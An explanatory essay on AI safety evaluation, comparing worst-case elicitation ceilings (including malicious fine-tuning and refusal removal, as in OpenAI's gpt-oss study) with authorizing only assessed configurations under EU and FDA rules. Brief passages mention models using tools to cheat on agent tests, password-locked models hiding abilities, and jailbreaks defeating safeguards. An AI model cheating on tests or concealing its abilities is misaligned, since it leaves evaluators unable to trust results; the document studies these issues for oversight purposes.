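# Bounding what an AI model can do across its configurations: strongest-elicitation ceilings and authorized configurations

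## Why one model has many configurations

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and stay the same from one use to the next. Running the model takes other software, which supplies the text it reads, limits how much it computes and carries its output to a person or another program. A model's configuration is everything set up around its weights when it runs: prompts, tools, scaffold (the software that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools), computing budget and safeguards. Before release, developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, and each test uses a particular configuration. After release, customers and attackers run the same weights in configurations that no tester tried.

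Suppose somebody wants a way into a computer network. In a chat window, the model receives the question and writes one answer, perhaps a thousand tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). It cannot look at the network or find out whether its advice works. An agent run gives the same weights a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to write the next command, for hundreds of rounds if necessary. A wrong guess does little harm, because the model sees the error message and can try something else in the next round.

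A test of the chat reply is weak evidence of what the model can do in the agent run. The Last Ones, an attack exercise from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it on fewer than 30 million tokens, according to the institute's *More compute, more capability*. That is 30,000 times the length of the chat reply, so a tester who looked only at single replies would have seen no sign that any model could finish the exercise.

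The tester also cannot add a fixed bonus to the chat score, because an agent run sometimes does worse. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of patient records, tested three models on the same 100 patients in three setups: a single reply with the relevant chart provided, an agent run with the same chart and 13 tools, and an agent run with only a patient identifier, where the model had to find the evidence itself. Outside diagnosis, the agent loop lowered every model's score on every task, by 0.07 to 0.19 on summarization and retrieval. Sessions that ran out of budget without a readable answer counted as zero. On diagnosis, where the evidence is scattered across years of records, the agents that searched for themselves beat the single reply by 0.14 to 0.34 on a severity-weighted accuracy measure.

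Rankings between models also change with the number of turns. Among the four leading coding agents in *UserSWE* (2026), a test built on conversations with simulated users, GPT-6 Astra ranked last through the third turn and first by the eighth. The gaps were small, with all four finishing within six percentage points of each other, but a one-turn test would still have put them in the wrong order.

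### The parts of a configuration

In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and other researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. They sort these gains by source, which can be more computation at run time, enhancements such as scaffolds and tools, or restricted assets such as classified data.

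The prompt is the easiest part to change. It holds the user's request and often a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or customer puts before the conversation. A clearer statement of the task, a few worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning can turn a failure into a success. A prompt that suits one model may also hide another's ability. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes, raises this problem for anyone who tests every model with identical wording.

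Tools do work that the model does badly or cannot do at all. A search engine supplies facts missing from the weights, and a debugger shows what a program does when it runs. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues say it was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's model card, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution on an exam of 2,500 expert-level questions. The run with tools could also use up to 3 million tokens, so the tools may not account for the whole gain.

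The scaffold controls what happens between calls to the model. In ReAct, a common design, the model repeatedly reasons about the next step, takes it and reads the result. Other designs divide the work among a planner that splits up the task, an actor that carries out the pieces and a rater that sends faulty work back. The same weights can play all three roles. The scaffold also manages memory. When a run outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the scaffold can replace the early part with a summary, a technique called context compaction. In a comparison by Starace (2026), *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, changing the scaffold shifted a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

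Models can also write scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for weaker ones, which raised the weaker models' scores without changing their weights. The successful scaffolds often moved steps into deterministic code, controlled the format of answers and broke problems into parts. Some of the gain came from regularities in the test that the scaffolds turned into rules, so it may not carry over to messier work. Still, the result means that next year's model may write the best scaffold for today's model.

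The inference budget limits inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. A larger budget allows either a longer run, in which the model can explore, check and repair its work, or several separate attempts, only one of which has to succeed. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they reason before they answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that larger token budgets substantially raised scores on several benchmarks, including in cybersecurity.

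Configurations also differ in their safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions. These include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and safety instructions in the system prompt. Trained refusals are stored in the model's weights, which is one reason fine-tuning is treated separately below. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. For the earlier Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported cyber capability "without safeguards", a configuration that ordinary customers are not supposed to reach. An attacker who bypasses the safeguards has in effect switched to a different configuration.

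Even the company that hosts a model can affect what it can do. Hosts differ in how much text they let the model take in and in how they quantise it, which means rounding its weights to save memory. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to record which host they used.

### Where fine-tuning stands

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, so a fine-tuned copy is strictly a different model, not a new configuration of the old one. This distinction matters less in a worst-case test, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how developers usually respond. They keep "low-refusal" versions of a model for testing only, with weaker safety restrictions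 and sometimes extra training in the capability of concern. The report's reason is that even attackers with few resources could get the same abilities through jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) or basic fine-tuning.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning among the code's examples of elicitation methods, along with computing budgets, scaffolds, tools and prompts. A worst-case test therefore has to cover both the original weights and the altered copies that a realistic attacker could make.

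### Elicitation and danger thresholds

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's full ability on a task by any of these means. Evaluators try prompts and settings on one group of test items, keep what helps, and then score the model on items they held back. Without the held-back items, they might mistake a prompt fitted to particular questions for ability. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using a handful of items for first exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. Under-elicitation occurs when a result is lower than the model could achieve in some available configuration.

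How hard an evaluator should try to elicit a model's capabilities depends on what they want to know. A company choosing a customer-service assistant cares about typical performance, and the network's guidance says elicitation need not aim at an upper bound. Safety testing usually aims at an upper bound. AISI has a checklist covering prompt design, scaffold construction and tools to help its evaluators elicit a model's full capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that developers' policies share the intention not to underestimate those capabilities.

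Such policies also set danger thresholds, levels of capability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or withhold release. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A capability evaluation provides evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold. It may test a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. It may also have novices attempt a simulated version of the whole task, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

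Evaluators need judgment to turn the results into a verdict. They often use human expert performance as the threshold a model must stay below, assuming that a novice whom the model helps to reach a level well below an expert's still cannot succeed. Agent tests are also hard to interpret because a model with tools can use them to cheat, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found in its own work, and a high score then overstates the model's ability.

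### 360 configurations before any prompt changes

A model that can be run with only 5 sets of tools, 6 scaffolds, 4 token budgets and 3 safeguard settings has 5 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 360 possible configurations. With ten alternative prompts, it has 3,600. Starace's comparison required 417 runs for each pairing of a model with a scaffold (139 questions, three attempts each). Testing all 360 configurations this way would take 150,120 runs for one model on one benchmark.

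The parts of a configuration interact, so an evaluator cannot test a baseline and each single change to it, 15 configurations in all, and work out the other 345 scores by addition. That would work only if each part added a fixed amount to the score. A command line is of little use if the budget runs out after three commands, and a scaffold that stops after its first answer gains little from a large budget. Goemans and colleagues observe that many breakthroughs come from combinations, as when a cyber agent has both a scaffold suited to finding flaws and the computing budget to try many exploits.

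Most of the 360 configurations are of no concern. Goemans and colleagues say that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do. They also address the objection that the base model still limits what a scaffold or a bigger budget can achieve, since Big Sleep and similar demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that cheap enhancements let more people reach a dangerous result, even when the most that anyone can achieve stays the same. That seems right, but evaluators still have the harder job of finding the few configurations that matter, and a developer may not find the best scaffold before release.

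### The claim that needs support

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let S(m, c) be the score of model m in configuration c on a dangerous task. Let C be the set of configurations that matter, and let T be the danger threshold, expressed on the same scale as the score. A developer who says that a model is below the threshold is claiming that

S(m, c) < T for every c in C.

If attackers can fine-tune m, the inequality must also hold for every altered copy they could make. Tests can establish it only for the configurations that someone has run. If C contains 360 configurations and 20 have been tested, the claim that the inequality holds for the other 340 rests on argument.

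People can disagree about what belongs in C. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks for an assessment that covers the system's architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. According to Goemans and colleagues, many developers now ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, which makes C larger for a state intelligence service than for a lone amateur. A state may also have classified data or specialised hardware that the developer cannot get for its tests. C also grows after release, as computation gets cheaper and people publish better scaffolds. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to leave a buffer for later techniques, or to treat a result as valid only for a limited time.

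One strategy is to test the model under the strongest elicitation evaluators can manage and treat the score plus a safety margin as a ceiling on S(m, c) for every configuration c in C. An alternative is to shrink C by authorizing only assessed configurations, or defined ranges of them, and using controls to keep the model out of the rest. A third proposal is to start from an assessed configuration, express each later improvement as the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to match it, and require a new assessment once that factor passes a set size.

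## The case for a ceiling tested under the strongest elicitation

Customers seldom tell a developer which scaffolds they have written for its model, and attackers never do. With a ceiling, which is the best tested score plus a safety margin, the developer doesn't need to know. If the ceiling holds and is below the danger threshold, every configuration it covers will also score below the threshold, including those nobody has thought of yet.

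One assessment can cover all 340 untested configurations in the earlier example. Evaluators do not need to score each one if they have good reason to believe that none exceeds the ceiling. Customers can then change prompts, swap tools or move to a new scaffold without asking permission or waiting for another test.

A ceiling still applies after a developer loses control of the weights. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR gave theft and open release as reasons to measure what a model could do once other people had improved it. Even a well-guarded model has many users who try many approaches, and METR considered it hard to bound in advance what clever prompts and tools might achieve. Outside evaluators may also suspect that a company has altered its model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do when the evaluator is actively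 trying to raise the score.

### The procedure and its inequality

Evaluators start by deciding whose efforts the ceiling must cover, which fixes the set C. They also pick a test task to stand in for the real attack, which they cannot carry out. A low score is reassuring only if the attack requires the skill the task measures. Otherwise, an attacker could succeed without that skill, and the ceiling would be on the wrong ability.

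Next, they need a low-refusal version of the model, because a refusal counts as a failure even when the model has the ability being tested. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the release version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, part of which rewarded it for complying, the model exceeded the human expert score of about 20%.

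With such a version in hand, the evaluators improve the prompts, tools, scaffold, fine-tuning and token budget on practice tasks, then score the best combinations on tasks they held back. Call the set of configurations they ran K, and let M be the best score among them:

M = max S(m, c) over all c in K.

They choose a safety margin d and accept the model only if

M + d < T.

Where attackers could fine-tune the model, the maximum also runs over the altered copies that the evaluators made.

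Let M* be the highest score the model could reach anywhere in C. Since K is part of C, M cannot exceed M*. Further testing can bring M closer to M*, but tests alone give only a lower bound on it. Let g be the remaining gap, M* − M. If g is no larger than d, then M* ≤ M + d < T, and the model is below the threshold in every configuration in C. If g is larger than d, the test gives no such assurance. The evaluators could measure g only by finding the best configuration in C, and then they would need no margin, so the conclusion about untested configurations depends on whether d is large enough.

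These inequalities hold for true scores. A measured score can be too high by luck, and the highest of forty noisy scores probably is. Held-back tasks and repeated runs reduce this error, and any that remains makes the verdict stricter than it should be.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and sets the danger threshold at solving 60% of them. The figures below are invented.

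| Configuration | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Release version, command line, simple scaffold | 22% |
| The same, with refusals removed | 31% |
| Refusals removed, better scaffold and a debugger | 39% |
| The same, with fine-tuning and ten times the tokens | 46% |

Here M is 46. With a margin of 10 points, the ceiling is 56, which is below the threshold of 60, so the developer accepts the model. If an outsider later publishes a scaffold that reaches 52%, the ceiling holds for a configuration the developer never saw. A scaffold that reaches 58% exceeds the ceiling but leaves the model below the threshold, and the developer learns that its margin was too small. If a scaffold reaches 63%, accepting the model was a mistake, although the developer could not have known this from the table.

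If the evaluators had stopped after removing refusals, the same margin would have given a ceiling of 41, which is 5 points below the score they later elicited. The main reason for putting a lot of effort into elicitation is that it lets evaluators measure capability they would otherwise have to guess.

A developer might set the margin d from its record on earlier models. If outsiders later beat its best pre-release scores on three of those models by 3, 6 and 8 points, a margin of 10 points would have covered all three. But three cases are weak evidence about a fourth, especially if the new model's scores are still rising at the largest token budget tested. To build such a record, METR recommends asking another team to try to beat the result and later comparing the projected ability with what agents achieve.

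### A red team in place of the attacker

Evaluators can also defend a small margin by showing that they are better at elicitation than the people they guard against. Joshua Clymer develops this argument in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and calls the method "human-bounding elicitation". A red team plays the attacker by prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning the model. If the team is at least as dangerous as the real attackers, its best result is an upper bound on theirs.

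Clymer compares the red team's labour and skill with those of the likely attackers. In his example, the red team has 100 full-time contractors, which is more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled than any of the terrorists. The team may also have resources that the terrorists lack, such as the developer's own training software, so it can try configurations outside C. Its best score could then be higher than M*, and d could be small. The developer would now support the ceiling with evidence about people and resources, which it can count more easily than it can search for undiscovered scaffolds. Some margin is still prudent, since a weaker team sometimes finds a trick that a stronger one missed.

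The comparison assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed, but scaffolds and fine-tuning methods improve. Clymer concedes that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. The 100 contractors would put in 3,000 person-days over 30 days, whereas 5,000 hobbyists who each spent one weekend on the same model would put in 10,000 and could continue the following month.

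Clymer answers that this does not make the terrorists more skilled than the red team. The contractors can read the same published work, and they keep their lead if the developer brings them back to repeat the tests with the new methods. The developer can also forecast improvements. This works as long as the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can notice a dangerous rise in capability and respond. A developer that has published the weights can also repeat the tests, but it cannot recall the copies, so its original ceiling has to hold even as methods improve.

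### METR's rules for counting failures

METR's 2024 guidelines build part of the margin into the score. The score is meant to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without evaluators having to do all of that work. Evaluators first do basic fine-tuning and supply the best scaffold and tools available. Then they read the failed runs and judge how easily someone could have fixed each one.

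METR distinguished three kinds of failure. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an unchecked answer submitted with plenty of budget left. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs, such as an agent checking every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, have an easy fix for the task at hand that might hurt performance on other tasks.

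Evaluators must repair spurious failures and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They try to reduce real failures on the practice tasks but leave any that appear in the final test. They can treat tradeoff failures as either spurious or real.

In the invented example, the model solved 46 of 100 tasks. Suppose 5 of its failures were spurious and 8 were tradeoffs. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives 51, and counting the tradeoffs as well gives 59. With a margin of 10, neither total passes. The evaluators could argue that the margin was partly meant to cover such failures and reduce it to 5. Then 51 would pass and 59 would not, so the verdict would depend on how they treated these 13 failures.

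METR proposed several checks on that discretion. A third party can read the transcripts to see whether the evaluators classified each failure correctly. The evaluators can apply the same procedure to a familiar model and see whether the score is plausible, or try it on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability until it reads a password. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that they believe their safety margin is sufficient.

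METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation by the method and that no experiment had confirmed its description of the three kinds of failure. The guidelines are best read as an early attempt to make d open to outside inspection.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied most of the procedure in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Developers of other open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues objected that determined attackers would fine-tune the model first. They used what they call malicious fine-tuning to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the other risk category OpenAI tracked, because they judged the model to be far from that category's threshold.

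The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To represent this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods and the model's highest reasoning setting.

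The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be below High. They also compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

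In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's benchmarks and below it on the others. It did not reach the human expert score on finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's biology benchmarks, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning.

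Extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. The gain on professional-level hacking challenges was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. Other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points. In simulated networks, which require an agent to chain many steps, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. A zero is good evidence that a model lacks necessary skills, but it doesn't show how far the model is from acquiring them, so it helps little in choosing d.

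Repeated attempts helped more. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each. They thought that a well-funded actor searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not. Whether a configuration with 367 attempts belongs in the relevant set therefore depends on the attack.

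OpenAI's reasoning had roughly the form M < S(o3) < T. The worst-case version of gpt-oss was below o3 on average, and o3 was below the High threshold. The safety margin was the distance between o3 and that threshold, which nobody quantified. In biology, the margin may have been small. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, described o3 as close to High. o3 had passed the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all but the laboratory-protocol test.

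METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. An outsider could see most of the evidence for M but not T, and so could not check whether M + d < T. Wallace and colleagues did not present their scores as final, since OpenAI also weighs threat models and safeguards when it decides.

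The study may also have missed the model's maximum. Wallace and colleagues point to small training sets, simple scaffolds, and the possibility that more training on documents they had filtered out would restore dangerous knowledge. Many of the failures in the hacking tests came from poor time management, badly formatted tool calls and giving up too early. Some of these look like the failures that METR's 2024 guidelines class as spurious. If they were, evaluators should have fixed them or counted the runs as successes, which would give a higher ceiling. OpenAI's researchers instead attributed the failures to general limits of the model that its earlier training had not removed.

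The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which is an error on the cautious side. The researchers did not maliciously fine-tune the other models, so they underestimated what attackers could do with them. They also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases could reach the threshold even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

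METR's review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to 8. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out 5 of the 7 recommendations on elicitation, including all 4 METR had marked urgent, but only 2 of the 6 on additional tests. METR was not asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. If a biology start-up retrained gpt-oss heavily for its own work and published the result, even a poorly funded attacker could download it, and the original ceiling would not cover the retrained model.

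### What developers have promised

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should specially train a model for each dangerous ability and then measure how capable it becomes. He says companies that don't test these versions underestimate the risk. According to Adler, only OpenAI had promised to test them, and its public reports did not make clear whether it was keeping that promise.

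Press reports supported his doubt. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had run its misuse tests on fine-tuned versions of only older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models. The gpt-oss study did include such fine-tuning, for a model whose weights OpenAI was about to release publicly.

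A commenter on Adler's post objected that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist at release, because people keep building better scaffolds. A reply accepted this but pointed out that companies sometimes have specialised versions in house and do not appear to test even those. The reply's point seems stronger, because a company can measure the versions it already has, whereas versions nobody has built have to be covered by a margin.

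The EU's code of practice gives several companies a shared minimum for elicitation. Under Appendix 3.2, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, providers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario they are assessing. They must also match the expected context of use, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools. That context includes uses the provider plans or is considering, and known uses of similar models that it cannot rule out for its own.

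A provider cannot copy a customer's secret scaffold when testing expected uses. Only the requirement about misuse actors can cover it, and that requires the provider to match those actors, not to outdo them as Clymer's red team would. The code therefore also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, improvements after the test and safeguards that fail. The chapter gives no figure or formula for the margin, but providers must describe it in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

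Under the code, evaluators should also have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The code is voluntary, and a company may show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

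Developers varied in the elicitation they reported for their 2025 models, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits, prompts revised after studying failures, and versions trained to be helpful without refusing. OpenAI also reported such versions for GPT-5 but did not specify which evaluations used them. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 parallel attempts in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its entry in the comparison lists no refusal-free or fine-tuned version. The comparison found no elicitation methods in the reports from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These companies may have done elicitation work without publishing it, but outsiders would still have no basis for judging M.

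OpenAI's own commitment may be about to change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit the EU code and a Californian law. The company described its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy that defines the High level, as still the foundation. By August it was rewriting that policy, after its newer model Astra came near the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

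## The case for authorizing specific configurations

Developers can avoid searching for the strongest configuration if they decide in advance which configurations may run. In the invented hacking example, the danger threshold was 60%. Suppose the developer offers only the release version with a command line and a simple scaffold, which solved 22% of the tasks. The developer then needs evidence about that one setup, and controls that keep customers from using any other. If an outsider later builds a scaffold that reaches 63%, the ceiling of 56% was wrong, but the claim about the authorized configuration is still true as long as nobody can run the new scaffold on the developer's model.

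Let A be the set of authorized configurations. The developer makes two claims:

S(m, c) < T for every c in A, and

m runs only in configurations that belong to A.

Evaluators can test the first claim directly when A is small. The second claim depends on access controls and their enforcement, so a developer can't make it about weights it has published.

This strategy also produces better evidence about safeguards. Evaluators run ceiling tests on a low-refusal version, so the score doesn't show whether the filters on the released product work. To authorize a configuration, they attack the product while its filters, refusals and system prompt are in place, so the results apply to the product customers will get. Appendix 3.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also calls for such tests. The more a developer's decision to release depends on its safeguards,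 the more thoroughly it must test them, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks.

Even when only one configuration is authorized, evaluators can miss a jailbreak, because the developer controls the system prompt but not what users type. However, the evaluators know which tools, scaffold and token budget an attacker will have, so they don't have to predict future scaffolds. The safety margin only has to cover measurement error and the user messages they didn't try.

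### The procedure

The developer first specifies the weights, system prompt, scaffold, tools, token budget and safeguards that make up the configuration. The description has to be exact enough for a computer to compare it with what is running. Software engineers make this kind of comparison with a hash, a short string calculated from a file, which changes if anyone edits a single character of the file.

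Next, evaluators assess the configuration against criteria written beforehand. One passing test may not be enough, especially if the developer sells fine-tuning, because that developer is authorizing a training procedure that produces a new copy of the model for each customer. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained one detector of false answers many times, changing only the random seed. Most copies scored about 0.97, but some scored close to chance. Roughly one in five fell below the required level, so testing a single copy would have passed the procedure about four times out of five.

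Choi and colleagues propose that developers state a required score and a tolerated failure rate, then count the training runs that fall short. They counted poor performance as failure, but evaluators could use the same method to count models that score too high on a dangerous task. If 59 runs in a row pass, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% would fail. Few developers collect such evidence. The researchers surveyed documentation pages for 300 fine-tuned models, and only three reported results from more than one training run.

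If the configuration passes, the developer approves it with limits, such as a maximum number of tokens per task, a list of permitted tools, a group of customers or an expiry date. The developer then has to record what runs. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for AI agents in banks, recommends a registry that holds the hash of every approved system prompt. Each time the agent starts, software compares the current prompt's hash with the registered one, and a mismatch suspends the agent until someone reviews the change. The framework also calls for a tamper-evident log of every action and tool call, which the bank's risk managers can read without going through the department that runs the agent.

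The weights need the same attention, because companies that host models sometimes change the weights without notice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial plants, advises operators to log the exact model version with every decision. It also advises them to replay a set of recorded faults at each update and accept the new version only if its responses pass an automatic check.

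Any change outside the limits goes back for assessment, even if it doesn't involve software. In finance, *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) lists changes to an approved agent that may need new tests and approval, such as a wider group of users, a different model, or a rearranged network of agents.

### Fixed lists and authorized ranges

A developer can write A as a list of complete configurations, each with its own hash, and have evaluators test every one. The two claims are then about as secure as claims of this kind can be. But if a customer corrects a spelling mistake in a system prompt, the resulting configuration is not on the list.

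Authorizing a range of configurations is more practical than authorizing a list of tested ones. The developer might allow any budget up to 1 million tokens, any selection from five named tools, and any system prompt that passes a filter. Customers can then make ordinary changes without asking. However, the range includes configurations that nobody has run, so the developer needs an argument about untested cases, which a list doesn't require.

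There are two ways to supply that argument. Evaluators can test the most capable configuration in the range and infer that the rest are weaker. Or the developer can define the permitted changes in advance, and a test each one must pass before it takes effect. Regulators have already written the second method into law for some products.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical device manufacturers often want to keep improving the AI in a device after it goes on sale. In the United States, they can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews both, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

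In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. This guidance replaced a version published under the same title eight months earlier (FDA, 2024). In that version, the test protocol had to include acceptance criteria set in advance, and the impact assessment had to weigh the benefits of the changes against their risks.

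For example, the plan for software that looks for fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, provided that each new version finds at least as many fractures as the original on a fixed set of test images. The manufacturer could not use the plan to extend the software to tumours, because the plan doesn't describe that change.

The guidance consists of recommendations, but the exemption is in a statute. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, removes the need for a new submission when a change follows an approved plan. Some devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Under the 2024 guidance, if the earlier device had a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorized, not with one altered under the plan. This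 prevents a series of small changes from lowering the standard for the next device.

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include software for assessing a person's creditworthiness. Providers must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a later change requires a new assessment if it was not foreseen in the first one and either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The obligations for credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, according to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026).

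A change within the approved limits can still cause trouble. Ferrario and Hatherley are concerned about users such as doctors, who learn from experience when to trust a diagnostic system. After a permitted update, the system may make different mistakes, so the doctors can no longer rely on that experience. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about a change once it exceeds a set size, because users would not read a notice for every update.

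### Material changes under the EU code

Under Measure 7.6 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer must update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. One such ground is a material change in what the model can do. The code lists further training, access to additional tools and more inference compute as possible causes. Another ground is a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems.

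A developer may therefore have to reassess a model whose weights have not changed. If adding a debugger or raising the token limit tenfold is a material change, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before offering the new version to customers. Developers must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which they may define by inference compute.

The code doesn't specify how many extra tokens or which tools make a change material. The developer makes that judgment first, and the EU's AI Office sees the result in the updated report. For its most capable models, the developer must send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities and tools haven't changed.

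A developer can avoid part of this work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. In comparisons of this kind, the code's glossary treats "model" as a single version, and versions may differ in their tools or safeguards as well as in their weights. The test can therefore compare two configurations of the same weights. Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for each risk:

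- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new version to cause the harm.
- The new version scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the two, including in tools and safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

The benchmark condition is easy to check but could miss a great deal, since a short test will not show what an agent can do with 30 million tokens. The last condition partly makes up for this because it covers known differences, such as a new debugger. If the developer could foresee the debugger's effect, good benchmark scores do not satisfy this condition. The code also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information about the older version.

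To qualify as a safe reference, the older version must either have been through a full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the EU published this part of the code. In both cases, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A version that passes the comparison doesn't need an independent outside evaluation or six-monthly updates.

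The code requires developers to describe the versions they offer, but it does not authorize specific configurations or limit a model to those that were assessed. It requires testing under strong elicitation to establish a ceiling, and combines this with reassessment when something important changes.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it cover general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Medical devices that use AI | Only as part of a device |
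| AI Act, predetermined changes | High-risk systems that continue to learn | Only as part of such a system |
| EU code, Measure 7.6 and Appendix 2.2 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, if the developer has signed |

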